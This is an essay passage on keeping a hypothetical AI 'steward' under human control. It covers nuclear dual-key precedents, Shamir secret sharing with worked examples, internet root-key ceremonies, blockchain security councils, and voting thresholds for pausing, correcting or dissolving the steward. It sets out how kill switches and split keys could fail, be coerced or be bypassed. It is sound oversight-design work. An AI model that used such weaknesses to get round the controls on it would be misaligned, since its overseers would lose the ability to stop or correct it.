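Britain had a more independent second key between 1959 and 1963, when it hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers answered to different governments, so neither government could use the weapons by itself.

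For other American weapons, Britain had to rely on promises. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two countries promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Knight-Boyle describes how an American law voided the agreement three years later. In 1950 Truman refused to promise in writing that he would consult Britain before using the bomb. A 1958 agreement set out how the two governments would reach a joint decision, but consultation would depend on the "circumstances at the time". A country that receives a promise of consultation about a steward should expect the same qualification and ask for a key if it can get one.

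A dual-key system would be suitable for correcting a steward, with the laboratory holding one key and a government the other, or two governments holding one each. It would be a poor way to control pausing, because either party could keep a dangerous steward running by doing nothing.

### A holder who is dead or out of reach

Britain's present nuclear force puts more weight on "always". A new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. If an attack has destroyed the government, the commander opens the letter, which reportedly tells him to retaliate, hold back, use his own judgement or place himself under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The submarines reportedly have no lock that needs a code from shore, since the people who knew the code might be dead. Britain relies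 instead on requiring several crew members to cooperate in a launch.

In Britain's letters of last resort, the prime minister decides in secret, perhaps years ahead, what submarine commanders should do if an attack kills the people who can authorize a launch. A steward's charter needs less secrecy because it does not have to keep an enemy uncertain about the response. It could publicly name successors and set how long the current holders must be out of contact before the keys pass to those successors.

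The Soviet submarine B-59 lost contact with Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade.

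The evidence is weak for the popular version, in which all three men had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. Other submariners from the same mission have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing, and it is unclear whether the rules gave Arkhipov a vote.

If Arkhipov did change Savitsky's mind, his position probably mattered more than the number of officers in the conversation. He held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, so he could contradict the captain more easily than a lieutenant could. A single disputed account of a case that ended well can't show how often a third officer would give in.

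### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Most of these controls make nuclear weapons harder to use, because leaving one unfired does no immediate harm. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, asks American planners to put more emphasis on avoiding accidents and "ill-informed or unwise" use. The counterargument is that deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that the weapons will work.

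With a steward, an ill-informed decision might just as easily be to leave it running. Suppose two officers share the power to pause it, and each has a 90 percent chance of being awake, reachable and willing to act when a pause is justified. If their chances are independent and both must agree, the pause goes ahead 81 percent of the time. If either can order it, it goes ahead 99 percent of the time, though the risk of a mistaken pause nearly doubles if each officer is equally prone to one. Letting either officer act alone seems reasonable for a halt of a few hours that leaves essential services running, but it would be a bad rule for corrections, because a correction could give control of the steward to whichever officer was easier to bribe.

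If two people must agree to a correction, they need a safe way to divide the code that authorizes it. Some American combination locks had four digits so that two people could each know half. But each person then had only 100 combinations to try, compared with 10,000 for a stranger. Cryptographers have since found ways to split a key so that one part alone reveals nothing about the whole key.

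## Splitting a key among many parties

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. If they use padlocks, every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the scientists would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

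Shamir, a cryptographer, replaced the padlocks with algebra that gives each scientist a single number. Any six scientists can combine their numbers to recover the secret, but any five learn nothing about it from theirs. The secret might be the combination to a cabinet or the code that authorizes a correction to a steward.

### Sharing a secret by hand

Suppose five holders share a code and any three of them should be able to recover it, which cryptographers call a 3-of-5 threshold. Shamir's method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. A dealer hides the code at the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three holders can work out the parabola and recover the code, but two can't, because many parabolas pass through their two points.

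The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 25 becomes 8 and −1 becomes 16.

Let the secret be 13. The dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 10 and 2, and forms the polynomial f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². Holder 1 receives f(1), which is 13 + 10 + 2 = 25, or 8 modulo 17. The same calculation gives holders 2 to 5 the values 7, 10, 0 and 11. The dealer then destroys the polynomial.

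If holders 1, 3 and 5 want to recover the secret, they know that the polynomial has the form s + ax + bx², where s is the secret. Their shares give them three equations:

- s + a + b = 8
- s + 3a + 9b = 10
- s + 5a + 25b = 11

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a + 8b = 2, and subtracting the second from the third gives 2a + 16b = 1. Subtracting the first of these results from the second gives 8b = −1. Since −1 is 16 modulo 17, b is 2. Then a is −7, or 10, and s is 8 − 10 − 2 = −4, or 13.

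Holders 1, 3 and 5 can recover the secret more quickly by adding 4 times holder 1's share, 3 times holder 3's and 11 times holder 5's, then reducing the sum modulo 17. Here the sum is 32 + 30 + 121 = 183, which reduces to 13. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part.

Without holder 5, the other two can compute only 32 + 30 = 62, or 11 modulo 17. They know that the secret is 11 + 11y modulo 17, where y is the missing share. The secret is 13 if y is 11, 1 if y is 13, and 0 if y is 16. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so the two holders know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. A real system uses a prime with dozens of digits so that nobody can guess the secret.

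The five holders can lose any two shares and still recover the secret from the other three. A thief who then steals two of those three learns nothing about the secret.

### Dealers, thieves and assembled keys

This simple version depends on an honest dealer. If the dealer gave holder 5 the number 12 instead of 11, holders 1, 3 and 5 would compute the secret as 7, and might not discover the mistake until an emergency.

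Verifiable secret sharing lets holders test their shares in advance. The dealer raises a public number to the power of each coefficient and publishes the results. In this example, the dealer could raise 9 to the powers 13, 10 and 2 modulo 103 and publish 93, 76 and 81. Holder 1 multiplies the three published numbers and gets 34 modulo 103. She then raises 9 to the power of her share, 8, and gets 34 again, so her share is correct. The other holders do a slightly longer calculation.

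With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 93 to the secret. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the numbers have hundreds of digits, but a large quantum computer could do it. A charter meant to last for decades would need a version that resists such computers.

Even an honest dealer knows the whole secret and could use it alone. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the five holders picks a random number, splits it into shares for all five, and then adds up the shares she receives. These totals are shares of the secret, which is the sum of the five random numbers and which no single person has ever known.

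The secret is also vulnerable when the holders use it. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques with a digital signature, a number that only someone with the secret key can compute but anyone can check. Three executives insert cards with their shares into a device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. But someone who tampered with the device could keep a copy of the key and then sign cheques alone.

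Threshold signatures solve this problem because nobody ever assembles the key. Each holder uses her share on her own computer to make a partial signature on one particular order, and any three partial signatures on that order combine into a complete one. This works because each holder can do her own part of the sum, which is roughly why the quick recovery method works too. Three holders who approve a one-hour pause of the steward therefore authorize only that pause.

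The last problem is slow theft. Someone who steals one share a year will have three after three years, unless the holders refresh their shares in the meantime. They do this by adding a polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, such as x + x². The shares become 10, 13, 5, 3 and 7, and the secret stays 13. A thief with the old shares of holders 1 and 3 and the new share of holder 5 would compute 3 instead of 13. Refreshing works only if holders destroy their old shares, because any three old shares still reveal the secret. If three former holders might have kept theirs, the system needs a new secret.

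A steward's founders may not need to split a key for most orders. They could give each holder a separate key and have the steward count valid signatures. This would be simpler and would show who signed, whereas an ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever holders made it. People who are owed reasons for a decision should at least know who made it. Splitting is necessary when the founders need to protect a secret, such as the key to an encrypted copy of the steward.

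### Rules about which holders agree

A threshold sets only the number of shares required, regardless of who holds them. If five regions have three holders each and any three of the fifteen can order a correction, one region's holders could order it by themselves. The founders might prefer to require three holders from three different regions.

Shamir suggests giving important people more shares. A company's president might have three, a vice-president two and an executive one, so that the president could sign a cheque alone. But no distribution of extra shares can produce the regional rule. Six holders, two from each of regions A, B and C, can be split into two groups that satisfy the rule, each with one holder from every region, so the six must together have at least twice the threshold number of shares. They can also be split into two groups that break the rule, one with both holders from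 A and one from B, the other with both from C and one from B. Both of these groups must fall below the threshold, so the six must also have less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

The solution is to treat each region as one party. The dealer makes five shares, one per region, with a threshold of three, and gives each region's share to all three of its holders. Three holders can then recover the key only if they come from three different regions, as in 270 of the 455 possible groups of three. A region that doesn't trust each of its holders to act alone can split its share again, so that two of the three must agree.

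A similar method works for other rules. Suppose a correction needs approval from the laboratory and any two of three governments. The dealer can write 13 as 9 + 4, give the laboratory the 9, and split the 4 among the governments so that any two can recover it. The laboratory can then block any correction by withholding the 9.

The algebra enforces only how the founders distributed the shares. A share assigned to South America still works if its holder moves to Washington and takes a job with the US government.

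### Command keys and renewal keys

The holders can use their shares to order the steward to stop or to permit it to continue. With a command key, the steward runs until enough holders sign an order to stop. With a renewal key, it stops when its current permit expires unless enough holders have signed a new one. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal for data-center chips is a renewal key whose permit lasts one minute.

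The same accident can have opposite effects under the two kinds of key. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the results are:

| | Command key | Renewal key |
|---|---|---|
| Three holders lose their shares | Nobody can order a stop | The steward stops when its permit expires |
| A thief copies three shares | The thief can stop the steward | The thief can keep the steward running after every holder has refused to renew |
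| Three holders want a stop and two object | The three order it | The three refuse to sign, and the steward stops when its permit expires |

Losing shares therefore risks a runaway steward under a command key and a sudden blackout under a renewal key. Holders would notice the loss sooner with a renewal key because they have to use it regularly, while the loss of a command key might go unnoticed for thirty years.

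The length of the permit matters as much as the number of signatures. If the permit lasts a year, holders who lose confidence in the steward may have to wait most of a year for it to stop. If it lasts a minute, people would have to leave the signing to machines, and renewal would no longer be evidence that anyone had thought about it. A permit of a month or so, with a separate command key for urgent pauses, seems better. Correction always needs a command key, since holders can't specify a change to the steward's goals by refusing to sign. If they lost too many shares of that key, they could no longer change the goals.

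### The internet's root key

Part of the internet has depended on a renewal key since 2010. When someone types in a web address, the Domain Name System (DNS) looks up the numerical address of the right machine, and digital signatures let computers check that the answer is genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, explains in *Inside the Room* that a single key, the root key signing key, signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone, the system's top level.

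IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for the ICANN affiliate that manages the root key. The key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", three of whom must take part to activate the hardware. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that operates the second key.

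Each officer takes home a metal key to a deposit box, not a piece of the root key. According to RIPE NCC (2020), the internet registry for Europe and the Middle East, the boxes hold the officers' smart cards and stay inside a safe at the site. A second safe contains the hardware, and two designated people must open the room together. The PIN for every card is 11223344, and the policy is public. The PIN hardly matters here, unlike the eight zeros that Blair described in the missile silos, because the security comes from the safes, the metal keys and the witnesses.

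Only recovery uses real secret sharing. Seven other people each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and once a year they must prove that they still have it. Reconstructing the key takes five shares, so they can lose two and still recover it. The policy requires written procedures for losing two to four shares and for losing more than four.

The root key is a renewal key because its signatures expire. Each can be valid for at most 21 days, and normally none may expire more than 180 days in the future. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the officers usually meet four times a year and produce enough signatures for three months. That source lists 58 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and July 2025.

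On 11 February 2020, the day before a key ceremony in El Segundo, staff found a faulty lock on a safe, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith had to drill the safe open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days. The ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. The officers had been present and willing, but they could not proceed until the safe was open. The delay did no harm because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks.

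Then the pandemic kept the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. If nobody had signed in time, parts of the internet could have failed in July, and ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" (Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). IANA's staff considered drilling the boxes open or asking officers to send in their keys. On the mailing list for the ceremonies, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

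IANA used a version of the first option. Four officers sent their keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) says that different employees received the officers' credentials separately and that only seven people would be on site. The officers followed online, and anyone could watch the broadcast. The participants signed nine months of material instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year.

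This was probably the right decision, and ICANN was open about it. But the hardware accepted three cards as usual, even though the people using them worked for the organization the officers were supposed to be independent of. Signing for nine months also meant that if the officers had later refused to sign, their refusal would have taken much longer to have any effect. A steward's holders would be tempted to make similar exceptions in a crisis, with far more at stake. The charter should name independent substitutes for absent holders in advance and limit how far ahead anyone may sign.

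Replacing the root key takes years. The operator generated a new one in April 2023 and another in April 2024 as it introduced new hardware. The 2024 key came into use on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Millions of computers have to accept a new root key. A single steward might need only one update, but its founders should still work out how to replace a key before they issue the first one.

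The ceremonies are good evidence that scattered people with ordinary jobs can look after keys and turn up on time for many years, but weak evidence of how they would behave in a dispute. Everyone involved wants the internet to keep working, and the officers have had little reason to refuse.

### An election nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study these methods, lost the result of its own election for directors and officers. Members voted with Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung (IACR, 2025), each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and all three parts were necessary.

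Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the key, but Yung had irretrievably lost his, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that the association cancelled the election and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as a trustee. For the rerun, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and wrote clearer instructions for the trustees.

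The purpose of the 3-of-3 rule was to prevent any two trustees from secretly decrypting individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Suppose each trustee has a 5 percent chance of losing a key and a 1 percent chance of being willing to cheat, independently of the others. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the count fails about 14 percent of the time, and enough trustees are willing to cheat in one election in a million. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the count fails 0.7 percent of the time, and enough trustees are willing to cheat in about three elections in ten thousand. The 2-of-3 rule is then better unless a leaked ballot is hundreds of times worse than a lost election.

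It does make each trustee's independence more important. Yung's replacement, Michel Abdalla, was the association's president, and his term was ending that year. That is no reason to suspect him, but a steward's charter should bar anyone with a stake in the decision from being a trustee, and that rule should be in place before a vacancy has to be filled quickly.

The IACR recovered within weeks because its members could vote again. The holders of a 3-of-3 command key would have no such remedy. If one share were lost, the other two holders could not order a stop. All three should therefore have to prove regularly that their shares work, as the holders of the root key's recovery shares do every year. A test just before voting opened might have saved the IACR's election.

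### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid 3-of-5 signature proves that somebody used at least three shares. It doesn't show whether the order was sensible, or whether the holders debated for a month, signed at gunpoint or handed their shares to one employer's staff. Splitting the key can raise the number of people an outsider must bribe or threaten, but the charter has to include other protections for those people.

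Even when enough holders combine their shares to recover the key, the machine stops only if a chip or switch checks the key and cuts the power. Whoever maintains that equipment could remove the check. The steward in this discussion obeys valid orders, but the government that controls the data centre's territory might not want it to receive them.

This is the main weakness of the split model weights in MacAskill's plan for Forethought. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights, a requirement MacAskill wants as a guard against an American takeover of the project.

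The weights could be stored this way, but each share in Shamir's scheme is about as large as the secret, so every founder would hold a file as big as the whole model. It makes more sense to encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key. A government that stole the encrypted file and five shares would then be unable to decrypt the weights.

But a model needs its decrypted weights to run, and a steward runs all the time. Once six founders had decrypted the weights, a working copy would be in the data centres, half of them on American soil. If the United States then seized those buildings, it might not need anyone's share of the key. The split would protect the stored copies but not the running copy, which is the one MacAskill is worried about.

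Protecting the running copy would require chips that keep the weights sealed inside and erase them unless six founders sign a new permit every month. The split key would then become a renewal key, and it would depend on hardware that the host government could not open or alter. The founders would need to inspect the chips before installing them and keep inspecting them afterwards. If they could not, the plan's kill switches would be a more reliable safeguard, provided some were physically outside American control.

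The threshold also means that any four founders could prevent decryption, either by refusing or by losing their shares. If a power failure then wiped the running copy, nobody could restart the steward from the encrypted one, and the founders would have dissolved it by accident. Having founders prove each year that they still hold their shares would make this much less likely.

The holders of six shares may also not decide independently. Five of the nine founders already share intelligence, so the United States could reach six with only its four closest partners and one other country. A compound rule could also require shares from at least two of the four chip-making founders. Even then, decrypting the weights for an upgrade would give the engineers the access they need to change the steward's goals. A correction should therefore require a separate set of signatures, which the steward would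 check before accepting the change.

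## How many holders must agree to each act

Cryptographers can make a key work for any two of nine holders or for any seven, but a steward's founders have to choose the number. The number should depend on the act. A short pause has to happen quickly and does limited harm if it is mistaken, so a few holders should be able to order one. Extending the pause should take more holders, correcting the steward should take many, and dissolving it should take nearly all. The AI Kill Switch Act also distinguishes milder orders from harsher ones, but one secretary could give any of them.

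### Agreeing and being overruled

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give a general method for choosing a threshold. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side she will be on in later votes. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she suffers when others make decisions against her interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can veto anything that would harm her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. If C(n) is the external cost and D(n) the decision-making cost when n people must agree, she should choose the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n).

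Decision-making costs rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. If an act needs five of nine holders and one of them asks too much for her vote, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all nine, no holder can be replaced, and the most stubborn will get the best terms. At the other extreme, a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, concedes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision-making costs were the only ones.

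Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority, since neither the harm a person expects from other people's decisions nor the effort of reaching agreement has to change suddenly at 51 percent. They also expect a rational person to want different thresholds for different decisions. If a decision could take away her property or rights, the harm she expects stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, so she will accept a great deal of bargaining for that protection. Correcting a steward's goals is a decision of this kind, while a two-day pause is much less threatening.

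Their argument applies to a steward, with two reservations. First, unanimity removes external costs only for people whose consent counts, so requiring all nine founders to agree does not protect Malawi. It also protects the founders only from new acts, and a founder whom the steward is already harming would be worse off under it. Second, they say themselves that their analysis has little relevance to a society with lasting, predictable coalitions if one of them is clearly dominant when people choose the rules. States often know who their allies will be, so each founder may argue for the threshold that suits its bloc.

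### Nine holders

Suppose nine holders share override authority. At any given time, each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable and a 10 percent chance of being captured, independently of the others. A wrongful act needs enough captured holders, and a justified one needs enough available holders.

| Holders required | Enough captured for a wrongful act | Enough available for a justified act |
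|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | about 100% |
| 2 | 23% | about 100% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 94.7% |
| 9 | one in a billion | 38.7% |

The last column gives optimistic estimates, because a captured holder might refuse to join a justified act. If captured holders always refuse, each holder has an 81 percent chance of being both available and honest. The chance of getting seven signatures then falls to 76 percent, and of getting nine to 15 percent.

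To choose a threshold, we also need to know how bad each error is. Let W be the harm from a wrongful act and F the harm from failing to carry out a justified one, and suppose occasions for the two errors are equally common. Raising the threshold from t to t + 1 prevents a wrongful act when exactly t holders are captured, and it blocks a justified act when exactly t are available. With the probabilities in the table, the extra signature is worth requiring if W/F exceeds 9^(2t − 9).

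If a wrongful act and a missed one are equally bad, the best threshold is five holders. Seven is best if a wrongful act is between 729 and about 59,000 times as bad as a missed one, which is plausible for a correction that could hand civilization to a faction. Nine is best only if a wrongful act is more than 4.8 million times as bad.

The case for a low threshold for a pause depends more on speed than on how harmless a pause is. By the same formula, two holders would be the right number only if failing to order a justified pause were at least 59,000 times as bad as ordering a wrongful one. But a holder who is available on a given day may still not answer the phone within ten minutes at three in the morning. If each holder has only a 30 percent chance of answering in time, at least five will answer about 10 percent of the time and at least two about 80 percent of the time. Two is then the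 best threshold even if the errors are equally bad.

Holders who want to correct or dissolve the steward can vote again the next week if somebody is ill. With a threshold of eight, enough holders would be available for the first vote 77 percent of the time, and for at least one of three votes 99 percent of the time, if different people were absent each time. Given these numbers, a reasonable charter would require two holders for a short pause, five to extend it, seven for a correction and eight for dissolution.

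### When five holders answer to one power

The table depends heavily on the assumption that holders are captured independently. But one power might be able to coerce five of the nine at once, for example if they rely on it for defence. This is plausible because five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan already share intelligence.

Once that power has coerced the five, it can order any act that needs five signatures or fewer. An act that needs seven also requires at least two of the other four holders to be captured, which has a 5.2 percent chance. An act that needs all nine requires all four to be captured, which has a one in 10,000 chance. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the power tries this, the overall risk of a wrongful act at a threshold of seven rises to about 0.05 percent, roughly 175 times the figure in the table.

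The power could also tell its five holders to refuse. The other four could still order a short pause, but they could not extend it, correct the steward or dissolve it. Raising the threshold would only make obstruction easier.

A power that controls c of the n holders cannot force an act if the threshold is greater than c, and it cannot block one if the threshold is at most n − c. No threshold meets both conditions if the power controls half the holders or more. With a threshold of seven out of nine, three holders can block a correction, so the founders should make sure that no power controls more than two.

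### Councils that can freeze a network

Some blockchain networks already have rules like this, and their software automatically carries out orders that meet them, much as the steward would. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Owners of its ARB tokens vote on changes and elect a Security Council of twelve. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows nine of the twelve to change the network's software immediately in a security emergency. Nine can also make routine changes, but only after waiting periods that give users who object time to withdraw their money.

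The token holders can make the same changes by majority vote if enough of them take part. The process typically takes at least 42 days. They can also abolish the council, or remove a member if five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour. The constitution advises voters not to elect more than three people from one organisation, since four could block any decision that needs nine of the twelve members.

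Under Arbitrum's earlier rules, seven council members could approve a routine change, which took effect after 13 days (3+7+3). An urgent change took effect immediately but needed nine members. Both now need nine, so they differ only in delay.

ZKsync, another Ethereum network, varies the number of signers with the act. Under one version of its rules, three council members could freeze the network for 12 hours, and nine could freeze it for seven days. A 2026 proposal reduced the council from twelve members to eight. It left the short freeze at three signers but kept the other thresholds at the same percentages, so the long freeze needed six.

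Arbitrum's council used its emergency power after a theft of about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project whose losses spread across several networks. Late on 20 April 2026, the council froze 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that law enforcement had given Arbitrum information about the thief's identity. Releasing the money would require a further decision through Arbitrum's governance.

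This is a sensible division of powers, and most users who replied to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved of the freeze. Several were uneasy about the method. The council had briefly rewritten the software so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief, and one user pointed out that the council could have done the same to anyone. Others complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the power. Arbitrum's constitution does limit the power to a "true security emergency", but the example it gives is a flaw that endangers the network itself, and it is debatable whether a theft from one project qualifies.

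Holders should have a key that can pause the steward and do nothing else. Arbitrum's council needs a high threshold for emergency actions because it can change almost anything, but a narrower power can safely have a lower threshold. In ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum, four of the council's eight members can act, but only to cancel malicious proposals.

The freeze also came at least a day after the weekend theft. The published accounts don't give separate times for collecting signatures and finding a safe method, but a steward could do far more harm in a day than a thief moving stolen money.

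### A pause that never ends

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop governments from keeping emergency powers indefinitely. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or so while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend it for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80 each time after that. If a vote fell short, the powers would lapse. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a similar but shorter one, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

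Renewal at a constant threshold can become a formality. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament can renew the declaration each year, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that renewal has become routine. An escalator, which raises the threshold with successive renewals, makes routine renewal harder because a government that keeps the same supporters will eventually have too few votes.

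Two of the nine holders could pause the steward for two days, and five could extend the pause for two weeks. A second extension would need six holders, and each later one would need seven. Requiring more than seven would make little sense, since seven holders could correct the steward instead of keeping it paused. The steward would resume automatically unless the holders voted to extend the pause, so nobody could make a pause permanent by not holding a vote.

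Ackerman could assume that ordinary law was a safe default, but letting a steward resume operating may not be safe. Three holders could end a long pause by refusing to renew it, even if the other six had good reason to fear the steward.

### Pauses as blackmail

If two holders were enough to pause the steward, they could threaten to pause it every week until the others gave them what they wanted. The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, had a similar problem for over a century. Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy's objection could end the session and cancel every law it had already passed.

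In 1669, for the first time, a single deputy's veto ended a session of the Sejm, Poland's parliament, before it had finished its deliberations. In 1688 one ended before the deputies had chosen a marshal to preside. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to use it, which was much cheaper than winning over a majority. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795.

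Dalibor Roháč (2008) defends the veto in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, where he argues that it secured religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while much of Europe was fighting over religion. This is a good argument for letting a minority block a law that threatens it, but a much weaker one for letting one deputy cancel everything else. In the veto's early years, an objection struck down only the law in question, and the Sejm could still pass others.

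A pause should likewise stop only the activity in dispute. If two holders object to the steward's fishing quotas, they should be able to suspend the quotas without affecting the power grid. The charter should also require a waiting period between pauses. According to OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm, ZKsync's council can repeat a 12-hour freeze only after three days and a seven-day freeze only after two weeks. But a council acting in bad faith might still keep the network frozen about half the time by repeating the seven-day freeze.

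A stricter rule would limit each holder to taking part in one pause a year that the others did not extend. Nine holders could then order at most four such pauses, or eight days in total. A holder who had used her allowance might be unable to help in a real emergency, but the others could still act. Two blackmailers could threaten only one pause, and everyone would know they couldn't repeat it for a year.

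### Dissolution under another name

If a correction needs seven holders and dissolution needs eight, seven holders who want to get rid of the steward have a reason to call their motion a correction. They could order the steward to stop running hospitals, power grids and food supplies but continue forecasting the weather. It would still be in office, and the order would not mention dissolution.

Arbitrum has a milder version of this problem. Proposals to change its constitution or software need more voters to take part than proposals to spend money, so somebody with limited support might label such a change as a spending proposal. The constitution advises members to vote against any proposal with the wrong label. That would be a poor safeguard for a steward, because the seven holders who chose the label would also judge it.

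The charter should instead classify an act by its effects. It could list the steward's core duties and require eight signatures for any correction that removed one of them. A court whose judges the holders do not appoint would settle disputes before the correction became valid. The court should consider all corrections from the previous ten years together, because seven holders could otherwise remove half of each duty one year and the rest the next.

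### Whether dissolution should be easy

Anyone who thinks a bad steward is worse than none may want these thresholds reversed. People have always lived without a steward, but a bad one could permanently harm everybody. If eight of the nine holders must agree to dissolve the steward, two frightened or corrupt holders could keep it in office against the wishes of the other seven.

The usual argument for a high threshold is that a pause already deals with the urgent danger. While the steward is paused, a failed vote on dissolution means some weeks of reduced services and another vote, which is much less harmful than wrongly dissolving a good steward. Having no steward would also be worse than it was before the steward took office, because hospitals and power companies would by then have forgotten how to manage without it. A low threshold would also help a government that the steward was preventing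 from invading its neighbour, since the government would need to win over only a few holders.

This reply works only while the pause lasts. If six holders want to dissolve the steward and three don't, the six can extend the pause only twice, after which the steward would go back to work even though most holders distrust it. If a majority votes for dissolution but falls short of eight, the charter could limit the steward to its essential duties for six months, as after a deadlock in a council, until the holders vote again. Without a final date for returning to full service, five holders could keep these limits in place indefinitely, which would in effect dissolve most of the steward without the eight votes required.

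## Representing people who are not yet born

Only the agreement of living people counts toward these thresholds. People born in 2150 have no vote, but they will live with the floods if eight of nine holders dissolve a steward that protects the world's coasts, or with dry wells if the holders keep a steward that is slowly draining the world's groundwater.

People who are not yet born may be by far the largest group with something at stake. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill expect future generations to outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. If votes on dissolving the steward were proportional to stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, living people would have almost none. Somebody alive would have to cast the rest on behalf of future people, and would in effect control the decision alone. Future people therefore need a representative with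 limited powers rather than a proportional share of the votes.

### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Voters choose their representatives and can remove those who serve them badly. People born in 2150 can do neither, so it is unclear in what sense anyone represents them now. A small child can't dismiss a guardian either, but a court can, after hearing from adults who know the child. A court has no such witnesses for people born in 2150, because nobody knows them yet.

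John and MacAskill suggest a partial substitute for dismissal, which is to make the pensions of members of a legislative chamber for future generations depend on how their decisions turned out decades later. If a member served at 40, for example, the members in office thirty years later might set her pension, knowing that their own successors would judge them in turn. This would encourage members to look well beyond the next election. But a decision that looks excellent after thirty years can still ruin people a century later, and each group of members might judge its predecessors generously in the hope of similar treatment.

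A more modest reply is that the living can authorize the office as a restraint on themselves. John and MacAskill divide the causes of short-sighted government into lack of knowledge, lack of motivation and bad institutional incentives. They take this division from Simon Caney and from Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, who edited *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016). A keyholder might not know how a dissolution would affect people in 2150, might care more about her own children, or might lose her job if she burdened today's voters. An official who counteracts these problems can be useful even though the unborn never chose her. But if the official's authority comes from people who agreed to restrain themselves, it is hard to see how she could overrule them forever.

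Nobody knows what future people will want. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", a fictional ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks today's Welsh people for clean air and bold choices. Her views are those of the office that invented her. In a debate about dissolving a steward, each side could likewise invent a child who supported its position, whether she was grateful for the steward's protection or resented never having lived without it.

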